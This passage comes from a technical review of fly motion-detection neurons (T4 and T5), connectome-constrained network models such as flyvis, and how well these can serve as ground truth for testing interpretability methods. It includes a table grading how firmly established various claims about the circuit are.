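*A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) models T4 with target voltages of −21 millivolts for acetylcholine, −68 for GABA and −65 for the cell's permanent leak. If every open conductance has the same strength, the cell's voltage is the average of their targets. With only the leak, the voltage is −65. Excitation alone raises it by 22 millivolts, to −43, and inhibition alone lowers it by 1.5. If the two effects added, excitation and inhibition together would raise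 the voltage by 20.5 millivolts. Instead they raise it by only 13.7, to −51.3, because inhibition also increases the denominator of the average.

The response depends on direction because excitation is fast, while inhibition is slow and comes from a neighbouring point. An edge moving in the non-preferred direction triggers the inhibition first, so the two overlap. In the preferred direction, much of the excitation takes effect before the inhibition builds up.

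Gruntman and colleagues fitted this model to each T5 cell using only single flashes of the 4.5° bars, which contain no motion. The fitted model predicted the cell's responses to moving bars and drifting gratings quite well, whereas adding up the responses to single flashes overestimated them. This is good evidence that the model captures the main features of the voltage response.

The source of T5's inhibition was less certain. T5's main inputs, apart from CT1, all release acetylcholine, so Gruntman and colleagues also tried a model in which a moving edge removes excitation instead of adding inhibition. The model fitted responses to the flashes used to set its parameters but did poorly on wider bars and on motion. The effect of removing excitation is limited because a cell can only lose excitation it was already receiving, and the loss also makes the denominator smaller. They concluded that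 T5 very probably receives local inhibition and suggested CT1 as a source.

### Multiplication by stopping inhibition

The same equation can produce enhancement if inhibition stops just as excitation arrives. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* proposed that Mi9 provides this inhibition to T4. Mi9 inhibits T4 in the dark, and a bright edge moving in the preferred direction switches Mi9 off shortly before exciting T4 through Mi1 and Tm3.

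In Groschner and colleagues' model, glutamate pulls a T4 cell's voltage toward −71 millivolts. With equal conductances again, the leak and Mi9's inhibition average out to a resting voltage of −68 millivolts in the dark. Switching off Mi9 alone raises the voltage by 3 millivolts, and adding excitation alone raises it by 15.7. Doing both raises it by 25, more than the sum of 18.7, so the cell needs no separate multiplying mechanism.

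Groschner and colleagues tested the proposal by recording voltages from T4 and from five cell types that feed it: Mi9, Mi1, Tm3, Mi4 and C3. Light switched Mi9 off, as proposed. When they applied glutamate to T4's dendrite, the cell's voltage fell by 3.7 millivolts and its input resistance, which measures how much its voltage changes for a given current, fell by 25%. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose by about 47% just before the cell responded. It did not rise when the edge moved in the opposite direction or when the edge was dark.

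They then used RNA interference to deplete GluClα, the receptor through which glutamate inhibits T4. The cell's resistance then stayed high and no longer rose when the edge passed. The peak response to a bright edge fell from 18.1 to 13.6 millivolts, but this drop is not a clean measure of the lost enhancement, because the treatment also raised the cell's resting voltage, leaving less room for excitation to raise it further.

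The change in tuning is more informative. An edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction produced 73% of the preferred-direction response in normal cells and 90% in treated cells. Groschner and colleagues therefore describe the receptor as weakening responses to other directions rather than strengthening the response to the preferred one. This is not quite what the three-arm model predicted. Mi9 does seem to take part in a multiplication-like step, but a benchmark would be misleading if it used a label such as "enhancer" to describe Mi9's effect on T4's tuning.

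Treated flies also turned too strongly when bright edges moved but responded normally to dark ones, and they had trouble keeping a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

This mechanism cannot work the same way in T5, because Tm9, the cell in Mi9's position, releases acetylcholine, and T5's dendrite lacks the GluClα receptor. Two excitatory inputs to a cell of this kind always raise its voltage by less than the sum of their separate effects. With the same numbers, each would raise the voltage by 22 millivolts alone, but together they would raise it by 29. This is consistent with Gruntman and colleagues' finding of no enhancement in T5's voltage.

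The enhancement in T5's calcium signals may arise when the cell converts voltage into calcium. Small voltage changes may produce little calcium and large ones disproportionately more, which would exaggerate the response to the preferred direction. Gruntman and colleagues include this step in their model to account for the enhancement. In a rival account, this conversion matters more and the voltage is a weighted sum over space and time, like the output of the slanted filters in the motion energy model. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* accepts that the fly computes motion with a linear mechanism of this kind, but says researchers had not yet worked out how the circuit implements it. Gruntman and colleagues object that the voltages they recorded were reliably smaller than a weighted sum would predict.

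Whether T5 shows enhancement may depend on whether one measures voltage or calcium. Anyone comparing an artificial unit with T5 has to decide whether the unit's activity represents voltage or calcium.

The mammalian retina solves a similar problem and, like the fly's visual system, separates brightening from darkening at the first synapse after the photoreceptors. Barlow and Levick proposed the veto, a form of delayed inhibition, based on the rabbit's retina. The resemblance makes delayed inhibition a plausible general solution, but we can't infer from it which cells or receptors the fly uses.

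### What newer maps and reviews settle

*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Lösche and colleagues, 2024) maps all the visual areas on one side of a male fly's brain. It sorts about 53,000 neurons into 727 types, including every input in the table above. Earlier detailed maps of the fly's visual system came from females and often covered only a few columns. The new map leaves little doubt that the main cell types exist and repeat across the eye.

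The map also includes neurotransmitter predictions based on the appearance of synapses. Nern and colleagues trained a neural network on 59 cell types whose transmitters were known, then tested it on other types. It did very well when they pooled the predictions for all cells of a type. But the transmitter alone does not determine whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, researchers had to find the receptor on T4 before they could be confident that Mi9's glutamate inhibits it.

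T4 and T5 are usually described as having four subtypes each, for upward, downward, front-to-back and back-to-front motion. T4's preferred directions shift gradually across the field of view, and *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* links them to the hexagonal grid of the eye. The four fixed directions that a network on a regular grid can have are therefore only an approximation of the fly's.

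This evidence does not settle the mechanism of direction selectivity. The review *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* says only that it "may involve" both enhancement and suppression. *Conditional protein tagging methods reveal highly specific subcellular distribution of ion channels*, which located the glutamate receptor on T4's dendrite, calls the computation "still not fully understood".

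### How much error is in the maps?

Research on the motion circuit has already produced one serious false lead. An earlier reconstruction found that Mi1 and Tm3 sample slightly different points in the scene, and that in about 70% of cases the offset lined up with T4's preferred direction, so the two cell types looked like the two inputs of a motion detector. Takemura and colleagues later used better images but could neither confirm nor refute the offset, partly because most of the Tm3 cells extended beyond the imaged block. They stopped treating the offset as the core of the detector.

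The earlier map had also found only six synapses from Mi9 and four from Mi4. By Takemura and colleagues' percentages, the true numbers are nearer 29 and 14 per T4 cell. The earlier counts were low mainly because that study had densely traced only one column, and many of these synapses lie at the edges of the dendrite. Ground truth based on that map would have given little weight to two of the cells that now seem most important for the timing.

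Large maps add a different source of error because they rely on software to find synapses. Shinomiya and colleagues checked such software against manual corrections. It usually reported too many synapses, but the totals for strong connections were predictable enough to correct. Its results for connections of about ten synapses or fewer were unreliable. A benchmark should probably leave these connections ungraded, since a method whose result differs from the map may be right.

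The most direct evidence on how much such errors matter to a trained model comes from a different circuit, the compass that tracks a fly's heading. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared nine versions of its wiring from four flies. In one fly, changing the software that detects synapses changed the reconstructed wiring about 80% as much as the wiring differed between the two most similar flies. On other measures of distance, the figure ranged from 56% to 115%.

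Yad and Nabila trained networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading, and the networks were accurate to within 1.6°. When they moved the learned parameters onto another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82° to 92°, compared with 90° for guessing. In a follow-up with networks trained to tolerate noise, they adjusted about 30 parameters to suit the new wiring. The error after a change of software fell only from 83° to 61°.

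Compass networks are an extreme case because they have to hold a value after the cue has gone, so small errors build up. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°. T4 only has to respond as an edge passes, so a motion network is probably more robust. The software comparison also comes from one fly and includes an older detector. But the finding about the wiring doesn't depend on the networks being fragile, and is a good reason to test a motion benchmark on more than one reconstruction.

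### An answer key

In the table below, a claim is settled if different kinds of evidence support it or the same result is found in independent maps. It is probable if the evidence is good but comes mainly from one approach or leaves a gap, and disputed if researchers draw conflicting conclusions. All the claims are about the fly, not networks built from its wiring.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
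|---|---|---|
| Direction selectivity first appears in T4 for brightening and T5 for darkening | Settled | Upstream cells lack it, and it survives when Haag and colleagues block T4 and T5 output |
| T4 and T5 each have four subtypes with roughly perpendicular or opposite preferred directions | Settled | Anatomy and recordings agree, though exact directions vary across the eye |
| The main inputs are those in the first table, in three clusters along the dendrite | Settled | Takemura and colleagues and Shinomiya and colleagues agree on T4, and Nern and colleagues find the same cell types in another fly |
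| T4 and T5 suppress responses to the non-preferred direction | Settled | Calcium and voltage recordings agree |
| Mi4 and C3 supply much of T4's suppression | Probable | Position, transmitter and timing fit, but other cells also inhibit T4 |
| CT1 supplies T5's local suppression | Probable | It is the only inhibitory input at the base, but its timing was unknown in 2019 |
| Mi9 inhibits T4 in the dark, and its release makes excitation more effective | Probable | Groschner and colleagues tested it directly, but depleted the receptor rather than silencing Mi9 |
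| An offset between Mi1 and Tm3 is the core of the T4 detector | Disputed | A better reconstruction could not reproduce the evidence |
| T5 enhances responses to its preferred direction | Disputed | Calcium imaging shows it, but the voltage recordings of Gruntman and colleagues do not |
| T4 and T5 use a correlator, a veto or a mixture of the two | Disputed | The answer may differ between the two cell types and between voltage and calcium |

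## How can a known motion circuit be put inside a network that can be tested?

The table above covers only flies, but testing an interpretability method requires a network. Researchers can build a motion detector into a network by hand, copy the fly's wiring and use training to set what the wiring map leaves out, or train a network to estimate motion and then compare it with biology. Building the detector by hand gives the most certain ground truth but also the most artificial network.

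### Building the detector by hand

The motion energy model fits easily into a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The designer can write each slanted filter's weights in directly, using recent frames for the time axis. Squaring takes more work, because the usual unit is a rectifier, which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. But a few rectifiers together come close to a square. With $[z]_+$ for a rectifier's output and any $x$ between −1 and 1,

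$$x^2\approx q(x)+q(-x),\qquad q(x)=\tfrac14[x]_+ +\tfrac12\big[x-\tfrac14\big]_+ +\tfrac12\big[x-\tfrac12\big]_+ +\tfrac12\big[x-\tfrac34\big]_+$$

The error is never more than 1/64. Each square takes eight rectifiers, so the four squares in a full detector take 32.

Even a hand-built network computes rightward and leftward energy as actual steps only if each has its own unit before the subtraction. If a single output unit adds up all 32 rectifiers, no unit carries either energy. Since the energy model and the correlator have the same output, "motion energy" would then describe how the designer thought about the network rather than a step inside it.

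A realistic test would put the detector inside a larger network that uses the motion signal for a task such as steering. During training, the network might learn to bypass the detector. Even if the designer freezes the detector's weights, the surrounding layers can learn a second way to compute motion, which would make the ground truth incomplete. One precaution is to give those layers only the current frame and the detector's final output, with no memory of earlier frames, so that they cannot detect motion themselves.

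Clark and Fitzgerald describe models of roughly this kind, including one that combined a correlator-type detector with adjustable normalisation, which rescales signals according to their strength. The normalisation improved motion estimates across varied natural scenes. The model's designers wanted to explain motion detection in flies, but it would also suit a benchmark, because the correlator is built in whatever values the adjustable parts take. Researchers have planted circuits in transformers, the architecture behind language models, for the same reason.

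### Copying the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built flyvis to test whether a wiring map and a task are enough to predict what individual neurons do. They combined two electron-microscope reconstructions, one of seven columns and one spanning all the visual areas on one side of the brain. Annotators had assigned columns to about 830 of the 1,801 neurons in the data, but to none of the T5 cells, so an algorithm inferred the rest from each cell's location and connections.

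The team then estimated how many synapses a cell of each type receives from every other type, in its own column and in nearby ones. They repeated this pattern over a hexagonal grid of 721 columns, which gave a network of 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Every column in the network has the same wiring, whereas a real fly's columns vary a little.

Synapse counts don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. Lappalainen and colleagues inferred most of the signs from the genes each cell type expresses, and guessed the neurotransmitter for a minority of types. The signs stay fixed during training, so any wrong guess is built into every model.

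Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$, which follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+V_i^{\text{rest}}+e_i+\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,[V_j]_+$$

Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value $V_i^{\text{rest}}$ at a speed set by the time constant $\tau_i$. This makes each neuron the same kind of slow filter that produced the correlator's delay. The term $e_i$ is the visual input, which only photoreceptors receive. The sum adds the signals from all the connected neurons. Neuron $j$ sends a signal proportional to its voltage when the voltage is above zero, and no signal otherwise. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of one synapse.

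Training can change only the time constants, resting voltages and synapse strengths, which cells of the same type share. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five, but training sets how strong an Mi1 synapse is compared with one from Tm3. CT1 counts as two types because the model gives it separate compartments in two visual areas. In total, the model has 734 trainable parameters, made up of 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths.

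Lappalainen and colleagues calculate how much each constraint reduces the number of parameters. A network of this size with no constraints would have about 2.2 billion. If cells of the same type share their properties and their pattern of incoming weights, the number falls to about 3 million. Limiting inputs to cells within five columns reduces it to about 385,000, and keeping only the type-to-type connections that exist in the map leaves about 55,000. Taking the relative strengths of connections from the synapse counts reduces it to 734.

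The flyvis equation adds or subtracts each input independently of the others, so a model T4 cell cannot reproduce the multiplication-like step that Groschner and colleagues found in the fly. An interpretability method that found no such step in flyvis would therefore be correct.

### Training flyvis to see motion

The training task is to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in a video. The videos come from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film with a public dataset that gives the true motion of every pixel. Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 sequences in greyscale and averaged the brightness over a small square of pixels for each of the 721 columns. They trained the network on clips of about 0.8 seconds, randomly flipping and rotating them, changing their contrast and brightness, and adding noise.

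A second network, the decoder, turns the activity of flyvis into an estimate of optic flow. Gradient descent adjusted both networks together for about 250,000 steps to reduce the error in this estimate. For the first part of training, Lappalainen and colleagues also penalised resting voltages that left any cell type silent or far too active. This penalty is a sensible way to keep the simulation working, but it also favours solutions in which every cell type is active.

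The decoder has 7,427 parameters, about ten times as many as flyvis itself. It receives only the current activity of the model neurons and has no memory, so it cannot detect motion from the video alone, and any delay has to come from the model neurons. But the decoder could still compare the delayed and undelayed signals. Dhawan notes that it receives input from 34 types of unit, only eight of which are T4 or T5 types. If some of the other 26 respond more slowly than others, the decoder could combine a slow signal from one column with a fast one from the next and rectify the result, which would make it a simple motion detector. The ground truth for the whole system therefore has to include the decoder, unless the test measures T4 and T5 directly.

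Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring and starting values, so the differences between them presumably come from randomness in training, including the random choice and alteration of clips. The trained models estimated motion better than both the decoder alone and networks with the fly's wiring but random parameters.

The flyvis models are still weak at the task by ordinary standards. On 16 *Sintel* sequences, Dhawan measured an average error of about 1,133 for ten flyvis models, compared with 1,210 for a predictor that always answers "no motion". Plain convolutional networks with the same total number of parameters had an error of 1,099, and larger ones with almost a million parameters had an error of 1,029. The comparison is rough because the release doesn't record which clips the flyvis models trained on, though any overlap would probably help flyvis. All ten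 flyvis models correctly judged the direction of simple drifting gratings, even at low contrast, so they do detect motion. But their error is only 6% lower than that of predicting no motion, which is a reason to doubt that the trained parameters make the best possible use of the wiring.

The choice of task is another assumption, since real flies use these cells for more than estimating optic flow. *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* (Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the task affects which stimuli the model neurons respond to. In *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* (2024), Lappalainen recalls that the team first planned to use several visual tasks and more complex synapses, and made its breakthrough by simplifying.

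### Why shared parameters make exhaustive tests affordable

Each synapse strength applies everywhere in the eye, so setting one strength to zero removes a whole class of connections, which has about 2,500 members on average. A researcher can test every class with 604 interventions rather than 1.5 million.

The saving matters because testing each item on the list once is rarely enough. Dhawan tested ten models on two behaviours with four ways of replacing the missing signal, and repeated everything three times because simulation results vary slightly between runs. That comes to about 145,000 measurements, while doing the same for every individual connection would take about 363 million.

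Sharing also makes it possible to look for backups, which single ablations miss, as in the OR network. There are 182,106 pairs of connection classes, so testing each pair once, in one model and on one behaviour, would take only slightly more measurements than Dhawan made. Without sharing, there would be over a trillion pairs of individual connections to test. Even with sharing, testing larger combinations soon becomes impractical, because there are about 36.5 million sets of three classes.

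Removing a class of connections, such as all those from Mi9 cells to T4c cells, shows the effect of losing the whole class, but not whether one connection within it matters more than another. It would therefore be unfair to mark down a circuit-discovery method that works on individual connections for results that differ at that level.

### Training first and comparing afterwards

Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, kept much less of the fly's anatomy than flyvis does. Their basic unit receives signals $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ from three neighbouring points, as T4 and T5 do. It filters each signal over the last 300 milliseconds, adds the results and rectifies the sum:

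$$r(t)=\Big[\,b+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\int_0^{300\,\text{ms}} f_k(u)\,s_k(t-u)\,du\Big]_+$$

Training sets the three filters $f_k$ and the offset $b$. Each unit has a mirror-image partner, whose output the network subtracts. The standard network has two such pairs. More elaborate versions rectify the inputs before combining them, and the most realistic one uses a conductance average like the one for T4 in the last section.

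The networks received panoramic photographs of natural scenes rotating at randomly changing speeds and had to estimate the current velocity. Mano and colleagues added noise to the input signals and to the output of each unit before the subtraction.

After training, one pair of units responded mainly to bright moving edges and the other to dark ones, like T4 and T5. As in the fly, each unit had a fast central input and two slower outer inputs with opposite signs. The design required neither result, and the pairs could have specialised in fast and slow motion instead. The split into bright and dark appeared even when Mano and colleagues trained the networks on gratings, in which light and dark are symmetrical. Adding a second pair more than doubled performance when noise was low, and further pairs helped less.

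The match was not perfect, because one of the slow filters began with a brief response of the wrong sign, which recordings from flies do not show. Some of the resemblance was also built in, since the designers chose the three inputs and imposed the mirror-image pairs. However, the best networks trained without the mirror-image rule also developed such pairs.

The mechanism a network learned depended on the amount of noise in its units' outputs during training. With little noise, units responded strongly to bright edges moving one way and dark edges moving the other way, and were only slightly direction-selective. The subtraction cancelled most of this response and left a small difference that indicated the motion. More noise made the cancellation unreliable, so networks trained with it developed units that were strongly direction-selective before the subtraction.

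Two networks could make a good test for interpretability methods if they had the same architecture and task but most of the direction selectivity arose at a different stage in each. A method that produced the same explanation for both would be wrong about at least one, and a grader could show this without deciding whether either network resembles a fly.

*Emergence of direction-selective retinal cell types in task-optimized deep learning models* (Murray, Wang and Lynch, 2022) applies a similar plan to the mammalian retina, where starburst amacrine cells pass direction-selective signals to certain ganglion cells. Murray, Wang and Lynch constrained a convolutional network based on the retina's connections and trained it to classify motion. According to Clark and Fitzgerald, the stimuli were patterns of random dots. After training, some units resembled starburst amacrine cells and others resembled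 these ganglion cells.

Murray, Wang and Lynch identified those units, and the mechanism connecting them, with a set of reverse-engineering methods. That is a reasonable way to study the network, but their account would be poor ground truth for a benchmark, because similar methods might agree with it only by making the same mistakes. The benchmark would need an independent check, such as an exhaustive set of interventions.

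Rideaux and Welchman's motion network takes its architecture from the visual cortex. As Clark and Fitzgerald describe it, training adjusted the network's filters to estimate the direction of naturalistic motion. Many of its units came to prefer horizontal or vertical motion, as cortical neurons do. Natural scenes also have more structure along those axes. Other units combined local motion signals much as neurons do in MT, a cortical area that responds to the motion of whole patterns. These similarities are between populations and don't establish the role of any particular unit or connection, so there is little to grade a proposed circuit against.

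### What each route lets researchers score

| Route | Known for certain | Assumed | What a method could be scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built detector in a larger network | The detector's function, steps and components | The rest of the network has not learned another way to detect motion | Function, algorithm and components |
| Flyvis | All its connections and parameters, and the effect of any intervention someone has measured | The wiring map, signs and task are close enough to the fly's for cells to keep their biological roles | Measured effects of connection classes and cell types, and more tentatively the roles of T4, T5 and their inputs |
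| The small networks of Mano and colleagues | The form of each unit's calculation and the filters it learned | Units that respond like T4 and T5 do the same job | The filters, and the stage at which direction selectivity arises |
| Retina and cortex networks | Their architecture and weights | Similar responses mean similar mechanisms | Measured effects of interventions, once someone has made them |

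For flyvis, methods should be scored separately on how well they match the measured effects and the biological roles, because the two can conflict. If a method indicates that Mi4 contributes little to direction selectivity in one of the models, and silencing Mi4 in that model confirms it, the method is right about the network even though Mi4 probably matters in the fly.

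## Does a network with the fly's wiring compute motion the way the fly does?

Some trained flyvis models detect motion in much the way the fly seems to, but others with the same wiring do not. Training optimizes only the decoder's estimate of optic flow. In flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion, but a model whose T4c cells respond to downward motion can estimate flow about as well, because the decoder can learn to treat their activity as a sign of downward motion. Findings about the fly are therefore only hypotheses about any particular trained network, and researchers have to test them against that network's activity.

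### Agreement with recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained flyvis without recordings of neural activity, so they could use recordings to test it. They simulated the flashes, bars and moving edges that experimenters had shown to flies, and compared the models' responses with those reported in 26 published studies. In the supplement, they report agreement for the ten models with the lowest task error, not for all 50.

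For 32 of the model's cell types, experiments had already established whether the cell responds more strongly to brightening or to darkening. The median response across the ensemble matched the known preference for all 32, and the single model with the lowest task error matched it for 30.

Models with the fly's wiring and random, untrained parameters also predicted these preferences accurately. An inhibitory connection turns a response to brightening into a response to darkening, so the fixed signs of the connections presumably largely determine each cell's preference. The 32 matches are therefore good evidence that the signs are right, but weak evidence that training reproduced the fly's mechanism.

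Direction selectivity is a better test, because the random models did poorly on it. As in flies, T4 cells in the trained ensemble were selective for moving bright edges and T5 cells for moving dark ones, while the cells that feed them were not direction-selective. But in the published *Peer Review File* (2024), a referee of the original manuscript pointed out that T5 cells in many of the models also responded to moving bright edges, unlike real T5 cells.

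Lappalainen and colleagues examined how selectivity arises in the group of similar models with the lowest average error. T4 receives fast excitation, and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. Most of its selectivity comes from the timing of Mi4's inhibition, which differs between the two directions. In T5, the timing of CT1's inhibition and Tm9's excitation both contribute. The simulated voltages of T4 and T5 showed suppression in the non-preferred direction and no enhancement in the preferred one, as in the voltage recordings of Gruntman, Romani and Reiser. The models were clearly wrong about Tm4, an input to T5, which responded to a flash of light with excitation instead of inhibition.

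In these models, T4 cells with the same preferred direction also excite one another, which strengthens their response when the whole scene moves together. Research on flies has concentrated on T4's inputs from earlier cells, so the answer key in the earlier section doesn't include these connections. An interpretability method that picked them out could still be right about the model.

The T5 result depends partly on a manual correction. The team's reconstruction had not fully captured the sideways offset of Tm9's input to T5, so they replaced it with the offset that Shinomiya and colleagues had reported. The correction used anatomical data rather than neural activity, so the recordings are still a fair test.

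Among the 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs. The correlation was 0.60, which accounts for only about 36% of the variation, so a model can do well on the task and still have unrealistic cells.

### One wiring diagram, three kinds of T4c

To see how the models differed, Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by the activity of each cell type during clips from *Sintel*. For T4c, the models fell into three clusters. In the first, T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, and the average task error was 5.297. In the second, it preferred downward motion, and the error was 5.316. In the third, it had no preferred direction, and the error was 5.357.

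The first two clusters differ in what Mi4 and Mi9 respond to. Both cells inhibit T4c, Mi4 from above the centre of T4c's receptive field and Mi9 from below it. In the upward models, as in flies, light switches Mi4 on and Mi9 off. A bright edge moving down therefore triggers Mi4's inhibition before it reaches the centre, which suppresses T4c's response. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so T4c responds. In the downward models, light switches Mi9 on and Mi4 off, so the inhibition comes from below and suppresses the response to upward motion. Both clusters use the same kind of veto, with the same connections and signs, but they prefer opposite directions.

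The statement "Mi4 supplies the inhibition that makes T4c selective" thus describes the upward models well but is probably false of the downward models. An interpretability method that gave this explanation for both would reproduce what is known about the fly but fail to detect how the models differ.

These two clusters differ in task error by less than 0.4%. It is hard to conclude much from such a small difference, especially because Dhawan could not establish how the team had calculated the error values stored with the released models.

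Choosing between clusters is even harder when nobody has recorded from the cell, as with TmY3. Many of the best models predict that TmY3 detects moving bright edges independently of T4 and T5. But TmY3 has four clusters, and it prefers front-to-back or downward motion in one, back-to-front motion in another, and no direction in the other two. Lappalainen and colleagues favour the first because only in that cluster do all of TmY3's main inputs have the right contrast preferences. The argument is sensible, but it relies on recordings of those inputs. A referee in the *Peer Review File* made the same point about T4c. Wiring and task training produced several candidate mechanisms, and choosing the realistic one took extra knowledge about the fly.

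### How often a single model matches the fly

The median of an ensemble can be right even when many of its members are wrong. Interpretability methods usually run on one network at a time, so a benchmark depends on how well individual models match the fly. In *FlyHack*, an unreviewed preprint, Dhawan measured the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models. The model's preferred direction was within 45° of the fly's in 190 of the 400 cases, compared with about 100 expected from random directions.

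The measurements used drifting gratings. Dhawan repeated them with flyvis's own moving-edge stimuli and got 190 again. Inconsistent angle definitions could also have caused mismatches, so Dhawan compared the models with rotated and mirrored versions of the fly's layout, but none fitted better.

In the extra comparisons that used gratings, 92 of the 210 mismatched model cells preferred roughly the opposite direction to the fly's, and 118 preferred a roughly perpendicular one. If the errors had been scattered evenly, the numbers would have been 70 and 140. The excess of reversals could arise if Mi4 and Mi9 often swap roles, though Dhawan did not test this.

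T4 matched the fly more often than T5 did, in 109 of 200 cases against 81. One possible reason is that training puts less pressure on T5 to have clean tuning, because the decoder relies mainly on T4. Lappalainen and colleagues found this reliance by replacing each cell type's signal to the decoder with its average. The ten models with the lowest recorded error did better than the rest, with 51 matches out of 80 in the moving-edge test, but more than a third of their cells still had the wrong preferred direction.

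Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues needed a model with realistic T4 and T5 cells to study collision detection. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), also an unreviewed preprint, they report that no single released model had correct direction selectivity in all eight subtypes. In the model with the lowest error, seven were correct, but T4d preferred dark edges and was only weakly selective. They fixed this by copying T4d's resting voltage, time constant and ten input strengths from the second-best model. Changing these 12 of the 734 parameters gave all eight subtypes the expected tuning. Lappalainen, who helped build the ensemble, is a coauthor.

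Dhawan found one model that got all eight preferred directions right in the grating test, and two that did in the moving-edge test. The two papers' findings are probably compatible, because Dhawan counted only preferred directions, while Garcia-Duran and colleagues also checked whether each cell preferred bright or dark edges and how selective it was.

Training a new ensemble might not solve the problem. In another unreviewed preprint, *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) retrained ensembles under nominally identical conditions. Task performance stayed similar, but the clusters with the lowest task error did not reliably have the tuning recorded in flies. Small variations in measured performance could also change which cluster had the lowest error.

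This is consistent with the correlation of 0.60, because a trend across 50 models can be real but too imprecise to choose between two clusters whose errors differ by less than half a percent. But it means that someone building a benchmark cannot assume that the cells in the model with the lowest error have their biological roles.

### Do the models see the fly's illusions?

Illusions are a tempting test because there is no obvious reason a network would make the same mistakes as the fly unless it used the same mechanism. Testing whether the wiring causes these mistakes also requires networks without it. Dhawan trained 15 ordinary convolutional networks, in three sizes, on the same task and tested them alongside the 50 flyvis models.

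The first version of the reverse-phi test could not distinguish a reverse-phi response from ordinary motion detection. Light and dark stripes moved forward by a quarter of a period at each step and swapped contrast. A contrast swap shifts such stripes by half a period, so the pattern on the screen was identical to one moving backward at the same speed. Of the 50 flyvis models, 49 signaled backward motion, as any working motion detector should have.

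Dhawan then switched to a pattern from fly experiments, in which every other stripe stays grey and the rest flip between light and dark at each step of about 4°. A model counted as reversing if its output pointed in the right direction in at least three of four trials without the flips, and roughly backward in at least three of four trials with them. Depending on the speed, between 14 and 46 of the 50 flyvis models reversed when the pattern repeated every 30°, and between 1 and 37 did when it repeated every 90°.

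The convolutional networks reversed too. With the 90° pattern moving at 66° per second, 37 of the 50 flyvis models and 13 of the 15 convolutional networks reversed. The two families differed more in some conditions, such as the 30° pattern at 99° per second, where 46 of the flyvis models reversed but only four of the convolutional networks did. The fly's wiring may not explain this difference, because the two kinds of network also differ in memory, decoder and training length.

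Both families show the illusion, which is not surprising. Subtracting the average brightness of each frame turns the three-level pattern back into ordinary contrast-swapping stripes at half strength, so the pattern still contains backward motion energy, which a network can detect without any fly-like circuit.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested more directly what the motion signals depend on. They trained a classifier to predict, from the T4 and T5 activity of their repaired model, whether an approaching object would hit the observer. When they flipped the object's contrast every third of a second, the predicted probability of a hit fell sharply at each flip and then recovered. They then designed textures for the object's surface using a correlator applied to the video, with no access to the network. Textures that minimised the correlator's output lowered the predicted probability to about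 0.3, while textures that maximised it kept the probability above 0.8.

That is good evidence that the repaired model's motion signals depend on the delayed correlations that a correlator measures. It does not show that the model contains a correlator, because a veto detector and a motion energy model also depend on those correlations.

A stationary pattern gave a clearer result. Flies turn when they see a still pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops abruptly across its width, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would signal motion in the direction the fly turns, and that the direction would switch when the pattern was reversed. Only three models passed for each orientation, and none for both. The typical response was less than 3% of the response to a moving grating. None of the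 convolutional networks passed either.

On this test, flyvis behaves more like an ordinary network than like a fly, possibly because of its training task. A network that estimates optic flow accurately should output zero motion when nothing moves, so training could have removed whatever imbalance causes the fly's mistake. Dhawan did not test this explanation, and also had to guess the brightness levels because the original values were unavailable.

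### How much does the exact wiring matter?

Lappalainen and colleagues trained further versions of flyvis with some of the anatomical data missing. Versions given only which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly. Including the sign of each connection was enough to predict contrast preferences. Including which individual cells connect was enough to predict which types are direction-selective, but predicting their preferred directions also required synapse counts. The need for synapse counts makes sense because T4's four subtypes differ mainly in where along the dendrite each input arrives and how strong it is there.

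Removing data also increases the number of trainable parameters, so these comparisons change two things at once. A referee in the *Peer Review File* suggested, as a cleaner control, training a network that has the same general statistics as the fly's wiring but not its specific connections.

In an unreviewed preprint, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared two networks trained to report the direction of a moving edge. One had the fly's wiring, and the other had the same number of neurons and connections but was wired at random. At first the fly's wiring seemed much better, with a loss of 0.514 after five training steps compared with 0.698 for the random wiring. But both networks had started from parameters already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, the advantage disappeared.

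Dhiman then made a stricter control by swapping the endpoints of pairs of connections, so that every neuron kept its original number of inputs and outputs. Five networks rewired this way had an average loss of 0.517 after five steps, compared with 0.516 for the fly's wiring.

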